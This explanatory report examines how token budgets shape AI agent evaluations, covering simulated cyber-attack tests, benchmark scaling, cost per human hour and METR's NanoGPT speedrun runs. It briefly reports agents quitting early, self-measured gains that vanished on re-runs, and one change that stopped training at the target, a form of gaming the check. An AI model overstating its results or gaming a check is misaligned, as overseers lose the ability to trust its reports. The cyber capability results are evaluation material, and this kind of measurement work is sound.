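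Three of the five models in McFadyen and colleagues' study were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had levelled off, apparently because it couldn't get any further. Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, had levelled off after completing most of the steps. But with only five runs, one extra step in any run would have counted as continued growth, so the plateau means only that no run completed another step between 50 million and 100 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* suggests performance would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models.

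Newer models also got further with the same budget. AISI reported that Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the whole attack, did so in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10. By July 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, had completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that result, from a joint test by AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

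The simulated network has no active defenders, and an agent is not penalized for setting off an alarm. On a defended network, a longer run would give defenders more chances to notice the agent and block it, so success rates might stop rising at a much smaller budget.

### Second tries and perfect selection

McFadyen and colleagues count a run as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even if the agent later replaced it with a wrong one. Their measured success rates therefore can't fall as the budget grows. This scoring is equivalent to having a perfect selector pick the best submission from each run, even in the runs without feedback, where the agent never learned which of its answers was correct.

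The researchers checked how much this matters by scoring only the first or the last submission in the runs without feedback. Success fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. It didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept their correct answers. A small pilot suggested that another language model could often pick the right submission. A user without such a selector should expect less from a long run than the published curves show.

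Counted this way, success was higher on every benchmark with further submissions than with the first alone. The gains averaged 6 points on FrontierMath, 10 on TerminalBench, 14 on both HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam.

Resubmission raised scores on SWE-Bench Pro by 14 points, while a larger budget added only 0.3. Agents made 90% of the 14-point gain within three or four submissions, well inside the typical budget, and then mostly began to repeat themselves. On SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath and HealthBench, at least 92% of unsolved runs ended because the agent kept giving equivalent answers. More tokens would have helped these runs little unless something prompted the agent to try a new approach.

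On TerminalBench, by contrast, about a third of the runs without feedback used up all 10 million tokens, which is another reason to expect gains from a higher cap. With feedback, agents made 90% of their gain within five submissions, compared with 14 without it.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the agents had no tools, and their long runs consisted largely of short guesses. Running beyond the typical budget gained them 15.5 points when they learned whether each guess was right, and 8.3 points when they didn't. The larger gain is a poor guide to performance on new questions, because giving that feedback requires already knowing the answer.

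### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues used the same runs to compare giving the whole budget to one long run with dividing it equally among ten independent runs. They counted the task as solved if any of the ten succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs began to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
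| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |

On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and TerminalBench, where agents use tools and build on their earlier work, one long run did better than ten short runs until the budget was large enough for each short run to make real progress. Even at the cap, ten runs had only a small advantage. On FrontierMath, the difference was 2.8 points, or two more solved out of 72 combinations of six models and 12 problems.

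The gains from short runs look much larger on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. But even with equal budgets, ten short runs may have used more tokens than the long run they were compared with, because a long run that starts repeating itself stops before using its whole budget. Without feedback, 98% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam and all runs on HealthBench ended this way.

Another problem with HealthBench is that GPT-4o-mini graded the answers. McFadyen and colleagues regraded a sample with two stronger models. Where the stronger models roughly agreed, the differences between their scores and GPT-4o-mini's had a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. The errors went about equally in both directions, so the researchers expect them to cancel out.

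The grader's errors cancel out in an average, but not when one high score out of ten is enough. In this comparison, an answer counted as correct if it scored above 0.38. Suppose every answer to a question should score 0.2. If the grader's errors were independent and followed a bell curve, one answer would have a 23% chance of scoring above 0.38, and at least one of ten would have a 92% chance. The errors actually cluster on particular questions, which reduces the effect, but some of the 28-point gain may still come from answers graded too high.

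Grading errors can't explain the gain on Humanity's Last Exam. There GPT-4o-mini accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers in the regraded sample.

Newer models gained less from restarts on all five benchmarks, though with only six models this is a rough pattern. Part of the reason could be that newer models have fewer unsolved tasks left to gain from. That can't explain all of it, because on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 solved fewer problems when the budget was split into ten short runs than when it was used for one long run. These models seem to make better use of what they learn during a long run.

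Adding agents that work together can also worsen performance on tasks that depend on a sequence of steps. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* describes tests of 180 arrangements of agents. The underlying paper of the same name found that a team with a central coordinator did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis that could be divided into parts. On sequential reasoning, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Extra agents also tended to help little or not at all once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

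### What newer models gain from a larger budget

A newer model's curve can be higher for three reasons, which McFadyen and colleagues call reach, reliability and efficiency. The model may solve a larger share of tasks in at least two runs (reach), succeed in a larger share of its runs on those tasks (reliability), or use fewer output tokens to solve them (efficiency).

Suppose an older model can solve 40 of 100 tasks and succeeds in 60% of its runs on them. Ignoring tasks it solves only once, its overall success rate is 24%. A newer model that can solve 60 of the tasks and succeeds in 80% of its runs on them has a rate of 48%. If the newer model had only been more efficient, its success rate would have risen at smaller budgets but levelled off at the same 24%, and anyone with enough money could have got the same results from the older model.

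McFadyen and colleagues used a regression to estimate how reach changed from the oldest to the newest model on tasks of average difficulty. Reach rose on all six benchmarks they analysed, by about 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on the short cyber tasks, 25 on TerminalBench, 19 on Humanity's Last Exam, 10 on HealthBench and 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability rose on every benchmark except HealthBench.

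Token efficiency improved less consistently. On the short cyber tasks, the newest model used about 75% fewer output tokens per solved task than the oldest. The reduction was about half on HealthBench, a third on TerminalBench and a fifth on SWE-Bench Pro, with no clear change on the other two benchmarks. Newer models also solve harder tasks, which tend to need more tokens, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only tasks that every model could solve. The reduction on cyber tasks was then about 60%, and the overall pattern stayed the same.

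On the short cyber tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, newer models started to succeed at smaller budgets and gained more from each further tenfold increase in budget. This suggests that even a large budget won't make an older model as good as a newer one.

### Smooth averages and sudden successes

The average success rate can rise smoothly with the budget even if success on each task comes suddenly. If the tasks in a suite need between 10,000 and 100 million tokens, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in the budget lets the agent complete another quarter of them. Average success then rises in a straight line on that scale, from 0% to 100%. But a single task that needs about 3 million tokens may go from almost certain failure at 1 million to almost certain success at 9 million.

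*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (ICML 2026) found that average success on two sets of agent tasks rose linearly with the logarithm of the token budget. On an individual task, though, success rose over a fairly narrow range of budgets, because successful runs tended to need similar numbers of tokens.

A longer run can therefore raise the chance of success from 10% to 90% with a much smaller increase in tokens than repeated attempts would need. With independent attempts, raising the chance of at least one success from 10% to 90% takes about 22 times as many attempts, whatever the success rate of a single attempt.

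The paper models this with a random walk, a process that moves forward or back at random. Suppose an agent has to get 200 steps ahead to finish a task, and each action takes it one step forward 60% of the time and one step back 40% of the time. It needs 1,000 actions on average. Lucky and unlucky actions largely even out over so many actions, so its chance of having finished rises from 10% at about 800 actions to 90% at about 1,200.

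The same invented example shows how a slightly better model can suddenly solve a new task. An agent that moves forward 49% of the time has only a 0.03% chance of getting 200 steps ahead, however large its budget. At 51%, it is certain to get there eventually, after 10,000 actions on average. The first agent's flat curve would not show how small an improvement it needed.

Real agents are more complicated, but the researchers found that new models succeeded on new tasks in ways that were hard to predict from older models. A smooth average is therefore weak evidence about whether the next model will complete a particular attack or proof. The slope of the average also depends on which tasks are in the suite. In the first example, success stops rising at 100 million tokens only because the suite has no harder tasks.

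Short runs can still be useful for comparing models. A run that stops at 1 million tokens without success shows that the agent needed more tokens or couldn't solve the task at all. By fitting a statistical model to 20 runs capped at that length, the researchers could tell successive generations of models apart. That takes at most 20 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the maximum for their full evaluation of 107 tasks. Predicting what either of two generations could do with 50 million tokens per run is much harder, and the researchers conclude that evaluators will have to keep raising budgets.

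### Runs that last for days

Some agents now work on one task for far longer than most evaluations allow. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, an agent has to rebuild a complete program without seeing its source code. The new version must produce exactly the same output as the original, including on tests the agent never sees. The 25 programs range from small Unix tools to programming-language interpreters.

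Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics program of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch estimates that a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks without AI. A $10 cap, at the top of the usual range for software benchmarks, would have stopped the run after about 4% of that spending.

Another run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. But agents that can keep working don't always succeed. When Epoch introduced the benchmark, Opus 4.7 led with 56%, and The Decoder reported that every model failed on the most complex programs. Epoch's leaderboard now allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, so a very slow run could reach the time limit before it used all its tokens.

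The original programs are public, so models may have seen their code in training. Epoch found that agents rebuilt several programs with no sign of memorisation and failed on some with signs of it. This suggests that memorisation doesn't explain most of the successes, though it could explain some of them.

OpenAI has measured how often its models could solve a single research problem with different amounts of compute. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when *n* points are placed in a plane. He conjectured that the largest possible number grows only slightly faster than *n*. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this, using ideas from algebraic number theory. OpenAI ran the compute tests after mathematicians had verified the proof.

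Even with the largest budget on OpenAI's chart, the model solved the problem only about half the time, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*. An evaluator who made one attempt at that budget would have had about a 50% chance of missing the ability, compared with about 6% for four independent attempts.

The problem was also well suited to a long search. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, briefly considered a similar approach but gave it up because such methods are slow and often fail. He told Scientific American that AI models can explore difficult paths for longer than mathematicians without getting overwhelmed. Another mathematician, Xiao Ma, later found that GPT-5.5 could also disprove the conjecture when given a small hint, which suggests that much of the difficulty was finding the right approach.

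OpenAI chose this problem for the test after its model had already solved it, so the result is a poor guide to open problems in general. For most of the Erdős conjectures Epoch tested, for example, repeated attempts all failed.

### Why some tasks keep rewarding compute

McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra compute helps when a task lets the agent search, revise its work, use tools or check its own answers. In its analysis of OpenAI's o1, ARC Prize, an organisation that runs reasoning benchmarks, expected accuracy to keep rising with the logarithm of compute as long as the search had an external verifier.

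Much of the evidence fits these explanations. An agent attacking a network can see whether it has gained access to another machine, and an agent writing a program can run it. Both get new information as they work and can build on it. On HealthBench, the agents had no tools and could only reconsider what they had already written, and their scores hardly changed.

Telling agents whether their answers were correct also helped most when they had no other way to check. It helped a great deal on Humanity's Last Exam, but had no significant effect on eventual success on TerminalBench or FrontierMath, where agents could test ideas by running code.

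SWE-Bench Pro is harder to explain, because its agents could run code too, yet they settled on an answer early and gained almost nothing from the last 14 million tokens. Perhaps the agents' own tests didn't reveal what was wrong with their solutions, although telling them that an answer was wrong helped only modestly. Or the benchmark may have few tasks that need between 16 million and 30 million tokens. Comparing existing benchmarks can't show which explanation is right, because they also differ in subject, length, grading and how much of the material models saw in training.

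An experiment could separate the explanations by giving agents the same software tasks with and without a good set of tests. In one version, the agent could run the tests at any time, and in the other it would have to write its own. In both, it would have to choose one final answer, which a separate set of hidden tests would score. Evaluators would need new tasks that take people anywhere from an hour to several weeks, with no large gaps between lengths.

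The evaluators would then assign runs at random to budgets of 1 million, 10 million or 100 million tokens and tell the agent its budget. In at least some runs, they would let agents continue after repeating themselves, to see whether any recovered. With 1,000 runs for each version at the largest budget, they could detect fairly small differences. If each of these 2,000 runs cost twice AISI's average for 50 million tokens, the total would be about $40,000 per model.

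If a lack of useful feedback causes plateaus, the success rate should keep rising in the version with tests after it has levelled off in the other. If both versions level off at the same budget while many longer tasks remain unsolved, the plateau has another cause, probably the limits of the model itself.

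## Is progress being bought with spending that outpaces human cost?

METR raises an agent's budget until its success rate levels off, regardless of cost, so the longer time horizons it reports could mask rising costs. If newer agents need far more money to reach that point, some of the tasks they can now complete may cost more to give to an agent than to a person.

### Ord's hourly cost

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord found what he called moderate evidence that spending on AI agents is outpacing human cost. Over seven years, the number of parameters in AI systems grew 4,000-fold, and the number of tokens they generate per task grew about 100,000-fold. Together, these suggest up to 400 million times as much computation per task. Over roughly the same period, time horizons grew about 4,000-fold, from the 2 seconds that Kwa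 and colleagues measured for GPT-2 to 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. For the cost of an hour's work to stay level, computation would have to become up to 100,000 times cheaper. Better processors and more efficient models have made it much cheaper, but these totals don't show whether the price has fallen that far.

Ord therefore asks what an agent costs per hour of human work:

$$\text{hourly cost}=\frac{C(h)}{h}$$

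Here *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon and *C*(*h*) is what the agent spends on a task of that length. An agent that spends $30 on a task that takes a person two hours has an hourly cost of $15, even if the agent finishes in ten minutes. If horizons and task costs both triple every year, the hourly cost stays the same. If task costs grow faster than horizons, agents become less competitive with people even as they take on longer tasks.

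METR's total spending can't supply *C*(*h*), because METR often continues well past the start of the plateau to make sure it has found one. Ord instead used a chart from METR's report on GPT-5, which plots time horizon against cost for several agents and for people. Both axes are logarithmic. At an hourly cost of *r*, spending *C* buys a task of length *h* = *C*/*r*, so

$$\log h=\log C-\log r$$

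Each hourly cost is therefore represented by a straight line with a slope of 1, and lines for lower hourly costs lie further to the left. The human curve nearly follows such a line because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The agents' curves rise steeply, then bend and flatten.

For each agent, Ord drew the leftmost line that touches the curve. He calls the point of contact the sweet spot because the agent's hourly cost is lowest there. Before that point, a 10% larger budget lets the agent do tasks that are more than 10% longer, and after it, less than 10% longer. Ord also says that diminishing returns start exactly at the sweet spot, but they start earlier, because by then the return on an extra dollar has already fallen to the average return on all the dollars so far. This error doesn't affect his figures.

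Ord puts the saturation point where the slope has fallen to one tenth of its value at the sweet spot, a threshold he accepts is somewhat arbitrary. From there, doubling the budget lengthens the horizon by only about 7%.

His readings from the chart include these:

| Worker | Where on the curve | Cost per human hour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
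| Grok 4 | Start of its final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Two-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | Full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |
| Human engineer | Lowest point | $120 |

At its full horizon, o3 would cost $525 for a task that a person does for $180, and it would fail half the time. Agents on the chart with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord concludes that unsustainable growth in inference spending probably accounts for part of METR's trend, and that practical uses of agents will increasingly lag behind it.

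### How much the chart can support

Ord was puzzled that OpenAI's models looked so much more expensive than Anthropic's and xAI's. METR seems to have estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from those of o1, an older model, and Ord thinks the true costs could be several times lower. He also acknowledges that the chart covers only a few models, that some curves jump at the end because agents hold back their answers until the last moment, and that he calculated no trend lines or correlations.

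The price problem is serious because the highest figures are all for OpenAI's models. At a third of the estimated price, o3 would cost $117 an hour at its full horizon, slightly less than the human. Without OpenAI's models, Ord's published readings show little sign that hourly costs rose over time. Grok 4 came out about a year after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had the same lowest hourly cost. Ord didn't plot cost against release date, so his correlation shows how cost varies with agents' horizons, not how it changed over time.

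A later METR chart, which includes more models and counts tokens instead of dollars, gives him some support, because models with longer horizons still tend to use more tokens. But OpenAI's models are closer to the others on this chart, which suggests that their estimated prices were indeed too high.

METR's David Rein, a co-author of the time-horizon paper, had given a much lower estimate of agents' costs in an interview recorded in September 2025 (Filan, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*). He said METR was limiting agents to something like 8 million tokens, which he thought was at least ten times cheaper than paying an expert on longer tasks.

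At $120 an hour, an expert would charge $960 for an eight-hour task, so by Rein's claim the agent would cost $96 or less. Ord's reading for GPT-5 on two-hour tasks is $240. If GPT-5 had a limit of about 8 million tokens, the two figures can't both be right, and inflated price estimates would explain the difference. But Rein was answering from memory and said he wished he knew the exact numbers. He also expected very long tasks to become expensive as models learned to make better use of extra compute.

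An error in a model's price multiplies all its costs by the same factor, so it can't explain why an agent's hourly cost rises with task length. GPT-5's hourly cost rose about ninefold between 45-minute and two-hour tasks. If its real price was a fifth of the estimate, the cost would have risen from $2.60 to $24 an hour. The agent would still have cost less than a person, but another ninefold rise would have brought it to more than $200 an hour.

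A continued rise in METR's time horizons can't settle whether progress depends on spending that outpaces human cost. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord* (February 2026), Ord says he wouldn't be surprised if time horizons kept rising partly through higher inference spending, because METR's benchmark doesn't account for cost.

He also allows that a task may become affordable some time after agents can first do it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that the dollar cost of a given capability falls so fast that the burden may not last. If costs halved every 2.6 months, as Erol and colleagues found for competition mathematics, o3's $350 would fall to the human rate in about four months.

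### Longer tasks or a larger share of human cost

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, published in February 2026 by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, counts a gain as inference scaling only if the agent's cost rises as a share of the human's cost for the same task. A person also costs more for eight hours of work than for one, and this doesn't mean they have become less productive. If tasks get twice as long and the agent's cost stays at 5% of the human's, the agent costs twice as much per task but is as cost-effective relative to a human as before.

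Developers can't indefinitely improve agents by spending a larger share of what a human would cost. An agent that goes from 1% of human cost to 100% no longer has a price advantage, whereas progress can continue in the same way if agents do longer tasks at a constant 1%.

Redwood expects an agent's cost to rise in proportion to task length at first, as a person's does. Beyond some length, it expects the agent to need disproportionately more compute, until extra compute adds little. With a better model, cost should stay proportional up to longer task lengths. Redwood's graphs of this pattern use invented data, labelled as fake, so they illustrate its expectations but aren't evidence for them.

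Ord's hourly cost is the human wage multiplied by Redwood's share of human cost, so the two are largely arguing about the same quantity. They differ in which point they look at on the curve of time horizon against spending. Suppose an old model has a horizon of one hour at 10% of the human cost and gains nothing from more spending. A new model reaches two hours at 10% and four hours at 100%. If human labor costs $120 an hour, the cost of a task at the model's longest horizon has risen from $12 to $480.

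Of that fortyfold increase, a factor of four comes from longer tasks and a factor of ten from spending a larger share of human cost. METR would measure two doublings of the horizon. One came from a better model at the same share of human cost, and the other from raising that share, which gave up the company's price advantage. Ord would be right that the hourly cost at the plateau had risen tenfold, and Redwood would be right that one of the two doublings didn't depend on that rise.

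Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 left agents' cost as a share of human cost unchanged, with exceptions such as the advances behind gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably depended on using much more compute relative to human cost. It also expects a long middle stretch on tasks that are easy to check, where eight times the compute might double the horizon. At that rate, the share quadruples with each doubling, so an agent that starts at 1% of human cost reaches the human price after 3.3 doublings, when its tasks are ten times as long.

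### Agents and people on the same research problems

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by giving agents and people the same problem and recording how both improve as they spend more. RE-Bench did this in 2024 with seven problems in machine-learning research engineering. In one, which Rein describes in the interview with Filan, the participant has to restore a neural network's scrambled embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent its inputs.

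METR points out that PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark in which agents reproduce published research, shows the same pattern as RE-Bench, with agents ahead at first and people overtaking them on larger budgets. The agents tested in both are long out of date, and RE-Bench's cost curves left out the cost of the computing used for experiments.

In METR's NanoGPT runs of July 2026, six models tried to shorten the time needed to train a small language model to a set target. They started from the speedrun's 78th record, 85.56 seconds, set in March 2026. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days, which covered both its own tokens and experiments on 32 Nvidia H100 processors. Agents often declared themselves finished early, and the harness then prompted them to continue.

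Agents' own measurements made progress look better than it was. Training time varies from run to run, so an agent that tests hundreds of versions will find some that look fast by luck. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions. If 650 equally fast versions had random timing errors with a standard deviation of 0.2%, the one with the lowest measured time would appear about 0.6% faster than the average.

METR re-ran every solution that claimed progress at least 40 times. It then compared the models by expenditure horizon, the budget at which a human catches up with the model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero because their apparent gains disappeared in the re-runs. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300, measured against METR's estimate of $2,500 in human labour for each 1% improvement. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, roughly as much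 as one or two human contributions.

The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted only the changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. At $2,500 of human labour per 1% speedup, those changes would have cost about $2,250 for Opus 4.8 and $1,250 for GPT-5.5. One change he rejected as too brittle stopped training as soon as the model reached the target.

Opus 4.8 had gained about 1.3% when it reached its horizon at $3,300. If it went on to spend the full $10,000, the last $6,700 added about 0.2 percentage points, or more than $30,000 per 1%. That is over ten times the human rate, and a company could have avoided that expense by stopping sooner.

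Most of the money went on experiments, which METR thinks its agents ran wastefully because processors were always available. But cheaper experiments or tokens would hardly have changed the horizon. Even if Opus 4.8 had made its 1.5% improvement at no cost, a human would have matched it after $3,750 of work. The agents' main limitation was a shortage of good ideas.

All six models had the same maximum budget, so a larger budget can't explain why the newer ones did better. This supports Redwood's view that better models account for much of the progress. But GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 also kept improving as their spending rose into the thousands of dollars, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 stopped improving early or never started. The newer models benefited more from a large budget, as Ord's argument requires.

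This is a small test, with one optimisation problem and one run per model. The human cost per 1% improvement also depends on the starting point. METR estimates that the speedrun's early improvements cost only about $200 per 1%, because contributors mostly imported known techniques. METR first tried starting agents from one of those early records, but didn't use the results as evidence because some models seemed to remember later human solutions. It found no sign of such recall in the runs from record 78.

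### Cheaply or not at all

In *Expenditure on Agents* (2026), a visibly unfinished note, Tom Cunningham of METR claims that, broadly, agents can either do a task for less than a human would charge or can't do it at all, with few tasks in between. He offers little data for this. If that's right, an agent would be expensive only for users who kept spending after it had reached its limits. Cunningham considers a weaker claim more useful and easier to test, namely that returns on spending diminish faster for agents than for people.

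He measures this with the elasticity, the percentage gain in value from spending 1% more. Suppose a company chooses its spending *E* to maximise value minus cost, *V*(*E*) − *E*. It stops when the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar of value, so *V*′(*E*) = 1. At that point the elasticity is

$$\varepsilon=V'(E)\,\frac{E}{V}=\frac{E}{V}$$

An agent with an elasticity of 0.2 therefore produces $5 of value per dollar, and a human workforce with an elasticity of 0.8 produces $1.25. A company that spent $100,000 on agents and $800,000 on people would get $500,000 of value from the agents and $1 million from the people. Agents would account for 11% of the spending and a third of the value. This calculation assumes that the value of the two kinds of work adds up, with neither making the other more productive.

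The elasticity also determines whether the stronger claim can hold. If the horizon grows as *C*<sup>*ε*</sup>, the hourly cost grows as *C*<sup>1−*ε*</sup>, and a user who accepts a higher hourly cost *r* gets a horizon proportional to *r*<sup>*ε*/(1−*ε*)</sup>. The table shows how much longer the tasks become for a user who is willing to pay ten times the human rate instead of just matching it:

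| Elasticity near the human price | Horizon after doubling the budget | Horizon at ten times the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.07 times as long | 1.3 times as long |
| 1/3 | 1.26 times as long | 3.2 times as long |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | 10 times as long |

If the elasticity is 0.1, which is Ord's saturation point, Cunningham is nearly right, because there are few tasks that an agent can do only at a higher cost than a human. If it is one third, as in Redwood's example of easily checked tasks, many tasks are possible for an agent only at that higher cost.

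GPT-5 fits the claim fairly well. On Ord's figures, its hourly cost matched a human's at a task length of two hours, and METR put its full horizon only 17 minutes higher, although METR may have stopped the runs before performance fully levelled off. But its hourly cost had risen from $13 to $120 as tasks lengthened, so "cheaply" describes its shorter tasks much better than its longest ones. The model o3 is a counterexample at its full horizon, unless its estimated price was about three times too high.

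In MirrorCode, Claude Opus 4.7 reconstructed gotree for $251, about 2% of the lowest estimate of the human cost ($12,000 for two 40-hour weeks at $150 an hour). Every model at first failed on the most complex programs. These results fit the pattern Cunningham describes, but the cost comparison uses one of the successes and relies on a guess about the human time.

The NanoGPT results support only his weaker claim. Human contributors kept gaining about 1% for every $2,500, while the newer agents gained roughly the same amount with each doubling of their spending, so the agents' returns diminished much faster. But these agents kept making gains after the first few dollars. Opus 4.8 was still finding improvements after spending thousands, though some cost much more than equivalent human gains. A benchmark that scores each task pass or fail would not show these small, expensive gains.

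### Data that would settle the dispute

A reader of Redwood's post suggested comparing how fast costs and horizons double. If horizons double every *d<sub>h</sub>* months and the cost of a task at the horizon doubles every *d<sub>c</sub>* months, the hourly cost changes each year by a factor of

$$2^{\,12/d_c-12/d_h}$$

If horizons doubled every four months and costs doubled every three, the hourly cost would double every year. An agent that now costs 10% of the human price would reach that price in a little over three years. If instead costs doubled every four months and horizons every three, the hourly cost would halve every year.

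This comparison requires knowing the cost at which each model's plateau begins, and that point is hard to locate. A better test would cap spending at a fixed share of human cost and measure the horizon. METR has already calculated the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at every token budget up to 32 million. Evaluators could do the same for each leading model since 2023, capping spending on each task at 1%, 10% or 100% of the human cost. For a one-hour task at $150 an hour, the caps would be $1.50, $15 and $150. Very short tasks would have to be left out, because 1% of the human cost of a ten-second task is less than half a cent.

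The costs should be based on the prices users paid when each model was released, and should include experiments and failed runs. Token counts should be published alongside them. METR (2026) adds that agents and people should ideally know their budgets in advance. That would require new runs at each cap, at least for a sample of models, to check the horizons calculated from runs with larger budgets.

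Evaluators would also need to compare human and agent costs at more than one score. METR notes that the ratio of human to agent cost is the same at every score only if their curves of score against cost have the same shape and differ by a constant factor in cost. Agents' curves flatten sooner, so a model could look cheap relative to humans at a low target score and expensive at a high one.

Plotting the three horizons against release date would show how much of the growth comes from better models and how much from higher spending. If the horizon at 10% of human cost doubled as fast as METR's published trend, rising relative costs would explain none of the growth, as Redwood suspects for most of 2025. If the published horizon, measured at the plateau, doubled every four months (three times a year) and the 10% horizon every six (twice a year), a third of the measured growth would depend on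 spending a larger share of what a human costs.

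## How the budget changes time horizons and the measured pace of progress

A fixed token cap, unlike a cap set as a share of human cost, is most likely to stop agents on the longest tasks. It can therefore lower a model's time horizon, and if it lowers newer models' horizons more, progress also looks slower. In July 2026 AISI published measurements of both effects.

### Tokens and human time

AISI took 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own short cyber tasks, and found the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each one. The software runs came from 20 models released between March 2023 and December 2025, and the cyber runs from 11 models released in the following months and the preceding ones, from April 2025 to April 2026. The minimum rose with the human time *t* roughly as a power law:

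$$T_{\min}(t)\approx c\,t^{\alpha},\qquad 0.7\lesssim\alpha\lesssim 1.0$$

A task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens if *α* is 1, and five times as many if *α* is 0.7. The successful runs that use the fewest tokens show the same pattern as typical runs, which contain wasted work. This suggests that much of the token use comes from the work itself, not just from agents wasting more on long tasks.

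A cap of *B* tokens therefore limits the length of task an agent can finish:

$$t_{\max}=\left(\frac{B}{c}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Suppose *α* is 1 and agents need 3 million tokens per human hour (an invented rate). A cap of 2.5 million then stops every task longer than 50 minutes, and a cap of 50 million stops those longer than about 17 hours. Four invented models, each able to do tasks four times as long as the last, would have these horizons:

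| Model | Horizon with enough tokens | Horizon at 2.5 million | Horizon at 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| B | 2 hours | 50 minutes | 2 hours |
| C | 8 hours | 50 minutes | 8 hours |
| D | 32 hours | 50 minutes | about 17 hours |

With the smaller token cap, progress seems to stop after model B. The larger cap shows all of the progress up to model C and about half of the gain from C to D. Extra tokens help C and D a great deal but don't help A, because it reaches the limit of its ability before it runs out of tokens.

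Real caps are less abrupt, partly because newer models need fewer tokens. Output tokens per task fell by 75% on the short cyber tasks between the oldest and newest models that McFadyen and colleagues compared. If total tokens per task fell by as much, the invented rate would drop to 750,000 tokens per human hour, and 2.5 million tokens would be enough for a task of 3 hours 20 minutes. A horizon measured at a small fixed cap can therefore keep rising because agents become more efficient.

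On some benchmarks, newer models also gain more from each tenfold increase in tokens. McFadyen and colleagues report a rank correlation between this gain and release date of 0.94 on the short cyber tasks, 0.60 on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, and 0.2 or lower on the other three benchmarks. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two orders matched exactly. However, AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

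### Fitting a horizon to runs that ran out of tokens

AISI estimates its horizons with what it calls a penalised-logistic fit to token-censored success rates. Censoring means that when a run stops at a token cap without success, the evaluators know only that it hadn't succeeded yet. For each cap, they count the successes within it and fit the usual logistic curve of success against the time tasks take humans, which gives a separate horizon for each cap.

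Suppose an agent makes 100 runs on a 30-minute task and 100 on a four-hour task. By 2.5 million tokens, 90 runs on the short task and 30 on the long one have succeeded. A logistic curve through those two points crosses 80% at 52 minutes, which is the agent's 80% time horizon. By 50 million tokens, the successes have risen to 98 and 85, and the horizon is 5.6 hours. This second horizon is longer than either task, so it relies on success continuing to fall at the same rate beyond four hours.

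If all 200 runs succeeded, an ordinary fit would give no finite estimate of the time horizon, because a longer horizon would always match the data slightly better. A penalised fit keeps the estimate finite by discouraging extreme values. But when an agent almost never fails, the estimate depends heavily on the size of the penalty.

Estimating the effect of a token cap from long runs can also exaggerate that effect, because an agent told to finish within 2.5 million tokens might have worked more directly.

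### What twenty times the tokens bought

AISI gives these approximate 80% horizons for its short cyber tasks:

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recent model | 40 minutes | 4 hours | 6 times |
| The frontier | 2 hours | 14 hours | 7 times |

If tokens were the only limit, a budget twenty times as large would have made the horizon 20 times as long with *α* at 1, or 72 times as long with *α* at 0.7. The measured gains are much smaller because agents also fail long tasks for other reasons, and because an 80% horizon requires most runs to finish within the budget, not just the one that uses the fewest tokens. Over this range, each doubling of the budget lengthened the horizon by a little over 50%.

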